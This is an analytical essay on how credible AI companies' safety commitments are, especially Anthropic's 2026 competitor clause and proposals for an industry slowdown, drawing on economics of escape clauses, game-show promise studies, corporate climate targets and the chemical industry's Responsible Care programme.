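Anthropic's 2026 policy separates what the company plans to do whatever its rivals do from stricter recommendations for the whole industry, which the company will not promise to follow alone. Since October 2024, earlier versions had allowed Anthropic to lower its safeguards because of a rival's conduct, so the 2026 policy is not quite right when it describes them as binding the company "without regard to whether other frontier AI developers would do the same".

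Appendix A of the new policy reverses the old clause. Anthropic promises to do more if its competitors' conduct makes that affordable:

- If it has or will soon have a "highly capable" model, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, it will require a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. It will delay development and deployment as needed, until it no longer believes that it has a significant lead.
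- If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or about to have one, can make a strong argument of that kind, it will at least match their overall precautions and delay until it can.
- If a competitor adopts a much better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar or lower cost, it will make a significant effort to match it, but will not necessarily delay anything.

"Highly capable" sets a high threshold. A model qualifies if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if automated research has plausibly doubled the pace of AI progress. The appendix requires no delay below that threshold, although Anthropic says it would "strongly consider" pausing in other cases.

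The first two promises also leave a large gap between them. Suppose Anthropic and three rivals all have highly capable models, and two of the rivals are careful but the third is not. Anthropic has no lead, and not every competitor has strong safeguards, so neither promise commits it to delay. A single careless rival therefore releases Anthropic from the commitment, as it could have under the 2024 clause.

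The burden of proof has also moved. OpenAI has to confirm that a rival is careless before it relaxes its safeguards, so they stay in place when it is unsure. Under Appendix A, Anthropic has to delay only if it has strong evidence that its rivals are careful or far behind, so it is free to continue when it is unsure. Williams and colleagues' objections about how little companies know of each other's models therefore make it hard for OpenAI to use its clause honestly, but also make it unlikely that Appendix A will ever force Anthropic to delay. Anthropic admits that in many cases it will not have enough information and will have to use its best judgement.

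Anthropic judges whether all three conditions are met, but its procedure for relying on rivals' conduct now requires much more than the 2024 clause did. Normally the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer approve a risk report. If a comparison with other developers plays "a major role" in a decision to go ahead, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that chooses some of Anthropic's directors, must both approve it explicitly. When Anthropic considers the industry's overall risk high and justifies its own models partly by comparison, it must also explain what it knows about competitors, how much the comparison mattered, and what it did to encourage regulation.

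### Slowing down if others do

In 2026, industry leaders applied the same condition to the pace of AI development as a whole. In June, Anthropic and OpenAI each endorsed having the option to slow or pause, and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind has also said he would support a pause. According to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), each statement depended on well-resourced companies in several countries, including the United States and China, stopping at the same time under the same verifiable terms. No company offered to pause first. The institute, which organised a 2023 open letter calling for a pause, objected that the proposals did not define what would trigger or end a pause, or who would decide.

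Some employees of AI companies share chief executives' reluctance to go first. In July, 1,171 employees signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement that says every company and country is under "intense competitive pressure" not to slow down alone. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for a coordinated slowdown.

Later proposals filled in some of the missing terms. In September, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) called on companies in democracies to coordinate on limits to "the rate of unchecked AI progress", with global coordination as a further step. Sam Altman, Elon Musk and Hassabis endorsed the essay within hours. But Berkowitz noted in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (2026) that they had yet to agree on what "slow" meant.

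OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, came closer to specifying a trigger in November. *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that he proposed perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, as a shared metric for industry-wide limits. A ceiling on perplexity and other measures could be much more precise than "slow", but he named neither the first ceiling nor a date for it to take effect, as the Chinese news site 凤凰网 noted in *OpenAI主动提议给AI发展“限速”，警告2027年AI或开始自我加速* (2026).

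The proposals are no clearer about when a slowdown would end. Under Pachocki's, developers would stay below the ceiling until the ability to understand and monitor AI reached a concrete milestone, which he did not specify. Amodei instead set an outer limit, writing that democracies can slow down only by as much as their lead over China, because Chinese projects would overtake them if they slowed further. The length of any slowdown would then depend on an estimate of that lead, and a company that wanted to speed up would have a reason to give a low estimate.

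To check compliance, Amodei proposed that each company give outside evaluators, such as METR's staff, the kind of access employees have. Anthropic committed to this on its own, and Altman said the same day that OpenAI would match it, as Constantin (2026) reports in *Sam Altman backs Dario Amodei's call to slow down*. This suggests that competition can spread precautions as well as erode them. Embedded evaluators could tell the public whether a company had kept to an agreed pace, but someone would still have to set that pace.

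David Sacks, a former Trump administration official, challenged Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down without waiting for the government. On 30 November, Amodei disclosed that Anthropic had delayed the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks, mainly to secure its weights and improve its alignment (how reliably the model behaves as its developers intend). Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, reports that no security incident prompted the delay. Anthropic did not need any rival's agreement to delay, so the competitive pressure that the companies cite does not rule out every unilateral slowdown.

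Anthropic had not promised the delay before announcing it. In the essay, it makes a smaller promise about future models. It will wait 14 days after training a new model before using it for research on improving later ones. This promise applies only to models that advance the frontier, and Anthropic calls it experimental.

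## Can an escape clause make a promise more credible?

Economists who study central banks and trade agreements have found that an escape clause can benefit those who rely on a promise. Few people believe that a government will keep a rigid promise through every crisis, so a promise with an exit may be easier to believe. This result depends on the government losing something when it uses the exit.

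### Overruling a central bank

In monetary policy, a government that has promised low inflation is tempted to let prices rise faster than workers expected when they agreed to their wages, because this raises employment for a while. Workers know this and demand higher wages in advance, so the country gets the inflation without the extra jobs. A strict rule would remove the temptation, but it would also stop the government from responding to a severe recession.

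In 1985 the economist Kenneth Rogoff proposed appointing a central banker who dislikes inflation more than the government does. Such a banker keeps average inflation low but reacts too weakly to large shocks. Susanne Lohmann's 1992 model adds an exit by letting the government overrule the banker at some loss to itself. As Debelle and Fischer summarize it in *How Independent Should a Central Bank Be*, the bank then responds "proportionately more strongly to large than to small disturbances". The banker can hold firm after a small shock, because overruling the bank would not be worth the loss to the government. After an extreme shock it would be, so the banker gives way and the government doesn't have to use the exit.

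New Zealand adopted a similar arrangement in 1989. The head of its central bank could lose the job for missing an agreed target, but the government kept the power to override the agreement in extreme circumstances, according to *Legislating for independence*, an entry in Te Ara, the national encyclopedia.

*Destabilizing Effects of Exchange-Rate Escape Clauses* (Obstfeld, 1991) gives the clearest example of how an escape clause might help, using a model of a country with a fixed exchange rate. Obstfeld compares each policy with an ideal one the government could follow only if it could bind itself completely. He expresses the shortfall as an equivalent increase in the size of the shocks hitting the economy. In one example, the shortfall is 41 percent under an unbreakable fixed rate, 32 percent under full discretion, and 26 percent if the government devalues only after a large enough shock.

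### A trade agreement with an exit

*The Optimal Design of International Trade Institutions* (Rosendorff and Milner, 2001) applies the idea to two governments that have promised each other low trade barriers. Each would gain if it alone raised its barriers, but both lose if both do. The textbook way to sustain such a promise is to threaten to end cooperation for good after any violation. The threat works until an industry in one country presses its government so hard that protecting the industry is worth more to the government than the whole agreement. The agreement then collapses, although both countries might have been better off tolerating a temporary lapse.

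In their model, a government can instead raise its barriers for one period if it visibly accepts a penalty. The other government tolerates this because it may need to do the same later. Article XIX of the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT) was a clause of this kind for industries seriously injured by imports. A country that used it had to compensate the affected exporters or accept retaliation.

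A simple example shows why the size of the penalty matters. Suppose keeping a promise costs its maker 10 in nine periods out of ten and 100 in the tenth. If the maker breaks the promise without paying for an exit, the arrangement ends for good, at a cost to the maker of 60.

With a rigid promise, the maker pays 10 in ordinary periods because that is cheaper than losing 60. In the first bad period it would rather lose 60 than pay 100, so the arrangement ends. If bad periods arrive at random, the promise lasts for nine ordinary periods on average, and its chance of surviving twenty periods is about 12 percent. An exit changes this only if its price is right:

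| Price of the exit | Ordinary period | Bad period | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | Maker pays 5 | Maker pays 5 | The arrangement survives, but the maker never does what it promised |
| 30 | Maker keeps the promise | Maker pays 30 | The promise resumes after each bad period |
| 80 | Maker keeps the promise | Maker abandons the arrangement | The same collapse as with a rigid promise |

Any price between 10 and 60 gives the result in the middle row.

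Rosendorff and Milner state the condition generally. Let B be what the maker gains in a given period by not doing what it promised, k the price of the exit, and K the highest price it would pay to save the arrangement. In each period, the maker bears whichever of the three is smallest. An exit therefore rescues a promise that would otherwise collapse if

B in ordinary periods < k ≤ K < B in bad periods.

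In the example, that is 10 < k ≤ 60 < 100.

The maker would keep even a rigid promise in bad periods if it stood to lose 200 when the arrangement ended, and an exit with a penalty of 30 would only excuse it from the promise one time in ten. If it stood to lose only 5, it would break the promise in the first ordinary period, whatever the exit penalty.

Voluntary AI commitments may often resemble the case where the loss is only 5. A country that wrecks a trade agreement loses its partners' low tariffs. A company that drops a safety pledge it made alone may lose some of its reputation, but no partner can withdraw a concession in return. An escape clause can't make a promise credible if its maker has little reason to keep it even in ordinary times.

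The model also depends on everyone being able to recover from a lapse. A year of extra tariffs on shoes does limited damage, and the country can remove them afterwards. If a company publishes the weights of a dangerous AI model during a single bad period, it cannot retrieve them by resuming its promise later. A penalty for using the escape clause that is set appropriately for the company could still be too low given the harm to everyone else.

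Escape clauses can also lead parties to promise more. According to Rosendorff and Milner, many countries would not have signed GATT without its safeguards, because they could not predict the political pressure they would face. An AI company might likewise promise very little if it had to keep its promise even in its worst year.

### The cheapest exit

An escape clause with well-chosen conditions does little good if a less demanding one is available. Countries invoked Article XIX, GATT's escape clause, only 150 times between 1950 and 1994. They used GATT's antidumping clause, which allows duties on imports sold below fair value and requires no compensation, more than 2,000 times after 1970. American companies behaved similarly. Their petitions under the US escape clause never averaged more than eleven a year, while their petitions for antidumping duties and for duties to offset foreign subsidies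 averaged 92 a year at their peak in the early 1980s.

Governments responded in the 1990s, when they created the World Trade Organization, by banning one of the easier alternatives, deals in which an exporting country "voluntarily" limited its own sales. They also made the official exit easier to take by suspending the right to retaliate during its first three years of use.

Rosendorff and Milner take these figures as support for their theory. Other researchers they cite attributed the American pattern to escape clause petitions being less likely to succeed. Rosendorff and Milner reply that governments rejected those petitions because granting them was costly. Even if they are right, the figures show only that people prefer less costly exits. There was no GATT without a costly exit for comparison, so the figures do not show that such an exit kept GATT in force.

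Their monetary examples come closer to testing survival but are only brief sketches. The postwar Bretton Woods system let a country devalue its currency in a "fundamental disequilibrium", a term even economists could not agree on. According to the paper, countries often invoked it and cooperation suffered. Europe's Exchange Rate Mechanism grew steadily less tolerant of devaluations, and Britain and Italy left it in 1992.

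In AI safety frameworks, the cheap exit is amendment power, since a company can rewrite a competitor clause instead of meeting its conditions.

### Who checks, and who pays?

An escape clause can depend on circumstances or on payment. If it applies only in a bad period, someone outside the company must be able to verify that the bad period has come. If the company must pay to use the clause, the price largely replaces that check, because no company would pay 30 to avoid a cost of 10. The outsider then only needs to confirm that the company paid.

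Rosendorff and Milner's model needs no court because countries penalise themselves for using the escape clause in order to stay in the agreement, and the international institution tells the others whether they have done so. An AI company could copy this by pledging, for instance, to delay its next launch by three months whenever it released a model without outside testing. Anyone could check whether it had waited. A duty to publish a paragraph of explanation would be just as visible but would be almost no penalty.

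Obstfeld adds that the penalty must fall on the person who makes the decision, and gives the example of cutting the policymaker's salary. A payment from company funds might have little effect on an executive whose bonus depends on the launch.

His main objection is that even an exit with the right penalty can fail because of what people expect. If workers expect a devaluation, they demand higher wages. Those wages cause unemployment at the existing exchange rate, which makes the fixed rate more painful to defend and a devaluation more likely. In one of his examples, the same penalty can lead to either a 13.5 percent or a 45 percent chance of devaluation in each period, depending only on what the market expects. The country does better than it would under an unbreakable fixed rate if the chance is 13.5 percent, and worse if it is 45 percent.

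The same thing can happen in the worked example. Suppose the exit costs 30, but rivals speed up because they expect the maker to use it. This raises the ordinary cost of keeping the promise from 10 to 40, so the maker uses the exit in every period, as the rivals expected. An exit cost of 50 would have prevented this, but one too close to 60 could end the arrangement if its value to the maker is slightly lower than everyone thought. Obstfeld considers this uncertainty pervasive in real economies, and an AI company's private estimate of what a delay would cost is hardly easier to observe.

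### Vague terms and the court behind them

Contract theorists defend loose wording on separate grounds. Merger agreements often let the buyer withdraw after a "material adverse change" in the target's business, and rarely define "material". Scott and Triantis (2005), in *Anticipating Litigation in Contract Design*, justify vague terms partly as a way to save money. The parties avoid drafting rules for events that may never happen, and a court fills in the details if one occurs.

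Savings on drafting do not fully explain the use of vague terms, because a fixed fall in the target's share price would be easy to write down and check. Choi and Triantis (2010) argue in *Strategic Vagueness in Contract Design* that such numbers are often misleading. A share price can fall because the whole market has fallen, and quarterly earnings can hold up while the business declines. A vague term can work better, even if the court is prone to error, because suing is expensive.

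Suppose a buyer walks away from a deal, and the seller can sue at a cost of $10 million and receive $30 million if it wins. The court decides correctly seven times in ten. A seller whose business is sound would recover $21 million on average, so it sues. A seller whose business has deteriorated would recover only $9 million on average, so it does not. The buyer can therefore escape only the bad deal, even though the court would decide three cases in ten wrongly. Any legal cost between $9 million and $21 million would have the same result.

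This works only if the court's judgment is correlated with the truth and the seller has to pay before knowing the outcome. If the promisor is the only judge, neither condition holds. A company that decides whether its own safeguards reduce risk to an "acceptable" level pays nothing for the decision and has an interest in concluding that they do.

Choi and Triantis describe a dispute that shows how a promisor might judge its own case. Hexion, a chemicals company, agreed to buy its competitor Huntsman for $10.6 billion and then tried to back out in 2008. It commissioned a solvency opinion to give it grounds to terminate. A Delaware court reprimanded Hexion for choosing and influencing its experts to get that opinion, and found no material adverse change. If the contract had left the decision to Hexion, the opinion would have been enough.

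Merger contracts often also let the buyer withdraw for a fee. The investment firm Cerberus paid $100 million to leave a $5 billion purchase of United Rentals, without claiming that the company had deteriorated. Other buyers have preferred the vague "material adverse change" clause because it let them leave without paying. In 2007, Kohlberg Kravis Roberts and Goldman Sachs cited such a change to avoid a $225 million fee for leaving their purchase of Harman, an audio equipment maker.

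Courts also make vague terms more precise over time, as they have with "reasonable best efforts". Improbable Research's *‘Optimally Vague’ contracts and their benefits to society* (2018) describes an argument by the economists Gennaioli and Ponzetto that vague clauses are worth using even when courts are very imperfect, because each ruling becomes a precedent for later contracts. A company that interprets its own policy leaves a precedent only if it publishes its reasoning.

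Without a judge, vagueness still helps mainly by making agreement easier. Choi and Triantis note that vague language lets each side interpret the terms as it prefers, and can hide a disagreement that would have stopped the deal. They add that managers have little reason to spend time on precision if they may have left before a dispute arises. A company's safety team and its sales team could both endorse "acceptable risk" for the same reasons.

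### What the theory predicts

A commitment is likely to last longest if using its escape clause brings a real penalty and outsiders can see whether the company has borne it. The company would probably keep such a commitment in ordinary times, use the clause occasionally and in public, and then resume the promise. A rigid commitment that is burdensome to keep would probably hold until the first period of severe pressure, when the company would break or withdraw it and not bring it back.

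If a company can use an escape clause without penalty and decides for itself when to do so, its conduct can be expected to fall short of the promise even in ordinary times. But the text may survive for years because nothing the company does contradicts it. Testing this prediction therefore requires examining the company's conduct as well as breaches and deleted sentences.

The theory also predicts that companies will choose the exit with the smallest penalty. Among the competitor clauses, OpenAI's comes closest to imposing one, since its conditions for relaxing safeguards include a public announcement. A company under pressure should prefer amending such a clause to invoking it, unless amending it is just as visible and carries as large a penalty.

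Even if companies more often break promises that have penalty-free escape clauses, the wording may not be the cause. Cukierman, Kiguel and Liviatan (1992), in *How Much to Commit to an Exchange Rate Rule*, observe that policymakers hold back from strong commitments because reneging on them carries a penalty. A company that already doubts it will keep a promise has the same reason to choose a penalty-free escape clause. Promises whose escape clauses carry a penalty may, in turn, look weaker than they are. Rosendorff and Milner expect parties to add escape clauses where future pressure is hardest to predict, so these promises may face harder conditions than rigid ones. The most informative comparison would be between two promises that the same company worded differently and then had to keep under the same pressure.

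## Outside AI, are hedged promises broken more often?

In a television game with thousands of dollars at stake, players who hedged a promise broke it more often than players who stated it plainly. But the players chose their own words, so the hedges may only have reflected what they already meant to do. Laboratory studies show that an excuse can also change what people do after they have promised. The evidence on companies is weaker because researchers have mostly studied vague wording and missed targets separately. The best-studied vague promise also had no inspectors and no real penalties.

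### What players said before they stole

*Malleable Lies* (2019), by Uyanga Turmunkh, Martijn van den Assem and Dennie van Dolder, analyses conversations from the British game show Golden Balls, which ran from 2007 to 2009. In the final round, two contestants each secretly choose to "split" or "steal" a jackpot that averaged more than $20,000. If both split, they share it. If only one steals, that contestant takes it all, and if both steal, neither gets anything. They talk briefly before choosing, mostly to persuade each other that they will split.

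The researchers assume that most people dislike lying, but dislike it less when they can later pass the lie off as the truth. A player who says "I will split" and then steals cannot do this. But a player who says "I came here to split" can claim a change of heart, and one who says "I will split if you split" can claim to have expected the other player to steal. The researchers call statements like the last two malleable and predict that players who intend to steal will prefer them.

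Turmunkh's doctoral thesis, *Ambiguity in Social Dilemmas* (2017), gives detailed figures from an earlier version of the study. The team transcribed the conversations in 282 episodes and sorted what the 564 players said by whether it was explicit and whether it was conditional.

| Kind of statement | Example | Players who used it | Share of them who stole |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unconditional and explicit | "I will split" | 211 | 34% |
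| Unconditional and implicit | "I want to split" | 316 | 42% |
| Conditional and explicit | "I will split if you split" | 39 | 41% |
| Conditional and implicit | "I think we should split" | 180 | 52% |
| None of these | "You seem like a nice person" | The rest | 68% |

Many players made several kinds of statement, so the first four groups overlap. To separate the effects, the researchers estimated each one while holding constant the other kinds of statement, the size of the jackpot, and traits such as the player's age, gender and education. Players who said "I will split" were 22 percentage points more likely to split than players who did not say it. The difference was 12 points for unconditional but implicit statements, and too small to distinguish from zero for both kinds of conditional statement.

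In the raw rates, a hedged statement was still a better sign than no statement. For conditional statements, that advantage disappeared once the researchers controlled for what else the same players had said.

The evidence on explicit conditions is thin because only 39 players stated one. The estimated effect is 5 points with a standard error of 8, which is compatible with no effect or with one as large as that of "I want to split". Some of these players may have been sincere. If the opponent had said "I will split", a player who answered with "if you split" was 23 points more likely to split, whereas without that assurance the estimate was slightly below zero. This difference, if real, would be relevant to competitor clauses, which have the same form. But it is based on a fraction of the 39 players, and other interactions between what the two players said were inconsistent in direction.

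A statement's grammar is also an imperfect guide to how much it commits the speaker. "It is not in my nature to steal" doesn't mention the coming choice, yet players who said something like it were 24 points more likely to split, about the same as for "I will split". Players who said the audience would condemn them for stealing were 17 points more likely to split. Neither "You can trust me" nor remarks that half the jackpot was plenty of money predicted what players chose. These subgroups are small (27 players appealed to their character), but the results suggest that a statement can be hard to disown without being an explicit promise.

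Repeating a promise did not detectably improve how well it predicted the player's choice. Players were also no more likely to split when their opponent had promised to. They may not have recognised the more reliable statements, or they may have recognised them and stolen anyway. Turmunkh could not tell which, because the show did not record what players believed.

### The same promise, with and without an excuse

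Golden Balls players chose their own words, so it is impossible to tell from the show what would have happened if a thief had been unable to hedge. *Promises, image concerns, and excuses* (2025), a laboratory experiment with 254 students, comes closer to answering this because it kept the promise the same and varied whether an excuse was available.

Each participant could take £10 and leave a partner with nothing, or give both of them £6. Some pairs could first exchange ready-made messages, and three quarters of those pairs exchanged the promise "I promise to do my best to implement Option B", meaning the equal division. The promise had to say "do my best" because participants could choose only if they finished a task in time, which was to count the ones in 15 grids of ones and zeros. Otherwise, a computer picked one of the two divisions at random.

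After the messages, some participants learned that they had five minutes for the task. In an informal trial nobody had needed more than 138 seconds, so a partner who received nothing could be almost sure that the other person had chosen that outcome. Other participants learned that the computer could cut them off at any second within the five minutes, so a partner who received nothing could not tell whether the other person had broken a promise or been cut off.

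Among participants who finished the task, and so could have kept their word, 24 percent broke their promise when they had no plausible excuse, compared with 51 percent when they had one. They promised before learning whether they would have a plausible excuse, so the second group did not include more people who had promised with an excuse in mind.

Both groups had made the same qualified promise, and most of those who lacked an excuse kept it. The rate of breaking it doubled when the partner could not see whether keeping it had been feasible. This bears directly on feasibility caveats because it shows that people use uncertainty about feasibility as an excuse. The experiment did not include an unqualified promise, so it does not show whether "do my best" did any harm by itself.

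Of the 45 participants who had promised and had an excuse, 22 still kept their word. Participants also showed no sign of working slowly in the hope that the computer would cut them off and choose for them. The groups were small, so the true effect of the excuse could be considerably larger or smaller than observed.

Making promises easier to check may reduce promise-breaking but also lead people to promise less, as transparency did in Lang and Schudy's experiment on campaign promises.

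### Do promises change behaviour or reveal it?

Hedged wording could cause people to break promises by making it less embarrassing to do so. It could also be a symptom, because people who doubt they will keep a promise choose looser words. Either way, an outsider who only wants to predict conduct can use the wording. But a government that persuades a company to delete "where feasible" gains much more if the wording is a cause.

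Some evidence suggests that even a plain promise mostly reflects how cooperative a person already is. In the trust game experiment reported in *Why do promises affect trustworthiness, or do they?*, participants who promised to be trustworthy were more likely to be so, even when the experimenters did not deliver their message. When the experimenters then let people communicate but not make promises, average cooperation did not fall. They concluded that promises had not made anyone more trustworthy, and that cooperative people were simply more likely to send them.

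A field experiment in another chapter of Turmunkh's thesis shows how easy this is to miss. The Erasmus School of Economics wanted more students to complete course evaluations, and the researchers randomly assigned students to different versions of the email about them. One version asked students whether they intended to take part. Undergraduates who answered yes completed 80 percent of their evaluations, compared with 11 percent for those who ignored the question.

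Asking students to commit themselves did not clearly increase participation. Undergraduates who received the question completed 18.6 percent of their evaluations overall, compared with 20.4 percent for those who received the ordinary email. The undergraduates who committed were mostly those who would have taken part anyway. Among master's students, the overall rate was 27.3 percent with the question and 24.8 percent without it, but the difference was not statistically significant after the researchers adjusted for differences between courses and students.

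The excuse experiment appears to contradict this, since exchanging messages raised the share of equal divisions from about 20 percent to 47 percent. But its comparison group could not communicate at all, while the trust game's comparison group could still send messages. The increase in the excuse experiment may therefore come from talking rather than from promising.

The malleability theory includes both explanations for hedging. Thieves choose loose words because they intend to steal, so the words are a symptom of that intention. But they choose them only because a plain lie is unpleasant, so some might have split if they had been unable to avoid saying "I will split". Turmunkh cites laboratory evidence for this aversion to plain lies. In a study by Serra-Garcia and colleagues, people preferred deceiving others with a vague but true message to telling an outright lie.

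Testing the second half would require making players speak plainly, and another game show provides something similar. Belot, Bhaskar and van de Ven (2006), in *A Public Dilemma*, found that players on that show cooperated 40 percent of the time and that a promise to cooperate was a good predictor of their decision. In a 2010 paper that Turmunkh cites, Belot and colleagues reported that players were more likely to keep a promise they had volunteered than one the host had prompted with a question. A firm statement drawn out of someone therefore does not seem to be as reliable as one the person chose to make.

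Both effects are probably real. The excuse experiment is the best evidence that the circumstances around a promise change behaviour, because it assigned those circumstances at random. No comparable experiment randomly assigned the wording of the promise, so the 22-point advantage of "I will split" is a guess at the most that better wording could achieve, not an estimate of its effect.

### Vague climate reports and difficult targets

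Companies publish many climate promises, and some must also report their emissions, so climate is the obvious place to look for a corporate version of Golden Balls. In *Cheap Talk in Corporate Climate Commitments*, Bingler, Kraus and colleagues (2024) used a language model adapted to climate texts to read 14,584 annual reports from 2010 to 2020, published by companies in the MSCI World index of large listed firms. They measured "cheap talk" by comparing the number of precise and imprecise climate commitments each company made.

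Companies with more cheap talk tended to have higher emissions and more risk to their reputations, according to a summary of the working-paper version, *How cheap talk in climate disclosures relates to climate initiatives*. This correlation fits the idea that companies that write vaguely do less, but it has another plausible explanation. A cement maker with no affordable way to reduce its emissions will emit a great deal, and it may write vaguely because it does not know what it can deliver. The finding also relates wording to emissions, not to whether companies kept their commitments, and an imprecise commitment is hard to break.

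Outside pressure seems to affect how companies write, so their wording may not reflect only what they intend. In the working paper, Leippold, Bingler and colleagues (2022) found that climate initiatives that engage directly with companies reduced cheap talk, while voluntary disclosure frameworks remained susceptible to it.

Other research measures how demanding a promise is instead of how vague it is. Ioannou, Li and Serafeim (2016) found that companies that set more difficult carbon emissions targets completed a higher percentage of them. One might expect the opposite if companies keep up a good record by promising little, as Downs and colleagues warned about treaties. The effect was stronger in heavily polluting industries and for projects that required new knowledge, and weaker where companies offered money for meeting the target.

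A difficult target may push a company to look for larger changes, but a company may also set a more difficult target than its rivals because it already has a way to reach it, such as a new factory under construction. Bolton and Kacperczyk (2021), in *Firm Commitments*, found that companies which joined two major programmes for setting emissions targets went on to cut their emissions further, but those companies may also have planned the cuts before joining. These results count against the view that voluntary promises are always empty, but they are weak evidence about hedging, because a target's difficulty doesn't determine how precisely it is worded.

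### What happened to the targets for 2020

Even an exact target can fail without public notice. In *Accountability of Corporate Emissions Reduction Targets*, Lu, Kim and Jiang followed 1,041 companies with emissions targets ending in 2020, using the companies' reports to CDP, a nonprofit that collects environmental data. Only 721 companies reported the outcome, and 88 of those (12 percent) had missed their target. The other 320 had either stopped mentioning the target or moved it to a later date.

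Finnair's 2020 target disappeared in a similar way, according to Columbia News Service's *How Companies are Shifting Climate Goalposts and Evading Accountability* (2025). In 2017 the airline said it would cut its emissions intensity by about 17 percent from the 2013 level by 2020. Its financial statements for 2020 did not mention that target but included two larger ones with later dates, to roughly halve its emissions by 2025 and to reach net zero by 2045.

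The researchers examined 117 companies whose vanished targets were for absolute emissions, meaning total tonnes, and estimated that 63 percent would have missed them. If the other vanished targets had failed at the same rate, about 290 of the 1,041 companies, or 28 percent, would have missed their targets. That is more than double the miss rate among companies that reported a result.

These targets contained a number and a date, which is about as precise as corporate promises get, but that wasn't enough to make companies keep them or even admit that they had failed. Without the written figures, though, the researchers could not have worked out afterwards that most of the 117 had been heading for failure. A promise to "reduce our footprint over time" would not have shown up as missing, because it has no deadline.

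Missing a target also had no visible consequences. Lu and colleagues found sustainability reports for 78 of the 88 companies that had missed their targets. Of these companies, 26 acknowledged that the target was incomplete, and only 16 said so in plain words such as "missing" or "fail to achieve". News databases contained stories about three of the 88 failures. Share prices, trading volumes and environmental ratings did not change significantly in response. New targets, by contrast, attracted wide coverage, and rating agencies treated them as good news.

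When nobody checks whether a company keeps its promises, the company is rewarded for making a promise and faces no penalty for breaking it, so it has little need to hedge. It can make a precise promise and then stop talking about it. Firm wording may therefore not be a sign of firm intention in these cases.

The oldest of these promises came due while many people still remembered them. Dietz and Hastreiter (2026) note that long-term net-zero targets span several decades and several generations of company leaders, whereas earlier pledges mostly concerned operational improvements by 2025 or 2030. Most of the executives who signed the net-zero targets will have left before anyone can check whether they were met.

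### The chemical industry's promise to improve

The American chemical industry's Responsible Care programme was a large-scale test of a vaguely worded promise. In 1984 a gas leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people, and by 1990 only 14 percent of Americans had a favourable opinion of the industry. The Chemical Manufacturers Association launched the programme in response in 1989 and required every member company to adopt it.

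The codes of Responsible Care, the Chemical Manufacturers Association's self-regulation program, contained more than 100 management practices but set no level of performance. The pollution code required "ongoing reduction of wastes and releases" without stating how much. *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (King and Lenox, 2000) notes that a company could comply by redesigning its production process or by using less paper in its offices. Each company assessed its own progress once a year and sent the result, signed by its chief executive, to the association. One of the association's board members called the approach a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". The association could expel members but had never expelled one for failing to meet the requirements.

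With no expulsions, compliance looked perfect. King and Lenox could examine plants' emissions instead because American law required plants to report their releases of toxic chemicals to the government. They collected these reports for 3,606 plants from 1987 to 1996 and weighted each chemical by how dangerous it was, so that a pound of arsenic counted as much as 5,000 pounds of rubbing alcohol. They then compared each plant's emissions with the amount expected for its size and type of production.

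Companies that polluted more than similar companies were more likely to be members. Members did not improve faster than non-members after joining. In the simplest comparison they improved more slowly, but the difference was not statistically significant when the researchers controlled for fixed differences between companies. The industry's total emissions, weighted by toxicity, fell by nearly half over the period, so a member could truthfully report "ongoing reduction" while improving more slowly than companies that had not made the promise.

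Members may have looked worse than they were. King and Lenox mention that members might have reported their emissions more carefully than other firms, or improved in ways the data did not cover, such as preparing for accidents. The programme might also have helped non-members improve by drawing public attention to them.

Gamper-Rabindran and Finger (2013), in *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?*, dealt more directly with the problem that dirtier companies chose to join. They studied 3,278 plants from 1988 to 2001, using statistical methods designed to separate the effect of membership from the reasons for joining. They found that membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9 percent relative to comparable plants. King and Lenox had already suggested one possible mechanism, that membership works as a kind of insurance by reassuring critics, so companies face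 less pressure and make less effort.

This evidence does not isolate the effect of wording. Responsible Care had vague standards, no outside inspection and no credible punishment, and any of the three could explain the result. King and Lenox put most weight on the missing sanctions. They contrast the programme with the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, through which American nuclear plants regulate each other. An earlier researcher had judged the institute highly successful. It has twice passed its assessment of a plant to the government regulator, which in one case ordered a shutdown. But the nuclear industry also had far fewer companies and less competition between them, so this comparison does not isolate the effect of sanctions either.

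In 2005 Responsible Care began to require certification by outsiders, which should have helped if the lack of inspection had been the main problem. Vidovic, Khanna and Delgado (2013) found that emissions from members' plants were already declining, and that their rate of decline relative to other plants did not change significantly after the requirement began. King is more optimistic about outside checks, writing in *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?* (Tuck School of Business) that effective programmes combine impartial evaluation with pressure from campaign groups or the threat of regulation.

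One possible reason for the disappointing result is that inspectors can only check what the text requires. If a code requires a company to have a waste-reduction programme, an honest auditor will certify any company that has one, even if the programme eliminates little waste. Vague wording would then limit what monitoring can achieve, although the vanished climate targets suggest that precise wording achieves little without monitoring.

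### What should carry over to AI companies

The effect of excuses is the most likely to carry over to AI companies. A company that relies on a feasibility caveat is in much the same position as the students whose partners could not see whether the computer had cut them off. A company might exploit that uncertainty even more readily than a student would, because several people share the decision and no one person has to feel like a promise-breaker. But an employee who knows the facts can leak them, which nobody in the experiment could do.

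Hedging is probably a weaker sign of intention in an AI company's policy than on Golden Balls. Players chose their words unprepared, minutes before acting on them. Lawyers and several departments revise a company's text, often years before the promise becomes difficult to keep, and a careful lawyer will add "as appropriate" to a promise everybody in the company means to honour. Outsiders may learn more from a change within one company's text, because differences in house style don't affect the comparison. For example, somebody had a reason to make the edit when xAI softened its promise to notify law enforcement.

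The finding about promises prompted by a game-show host gives some reason to expect less from pledges that companies sign at a government's request than from policies they write unprompted. But the finding comes from only one show, and a company that signs a pledge beside a president may feel more bound by it than a contestant does by a promise made in answer to a host's question.

AI companies may be less likely to drop a commitment quietly. Only about a dozen have published safety frameworks, and researchers keep copies and compare versions, whereas few people were following 1,041 climate targets. But outsiders can see much less of what AI companies do than they could of chemical plants. King and Lenox could judge Responsible Care only because the law required emissions reports from any plant that handled enough toxic chemicals and had at least ten full-time employees, whether or not its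 owner had promised anything. There is no similar record of how thoroughly AI companies test their models, so a programme that performed as badly as Responsible Care could look successful for years.

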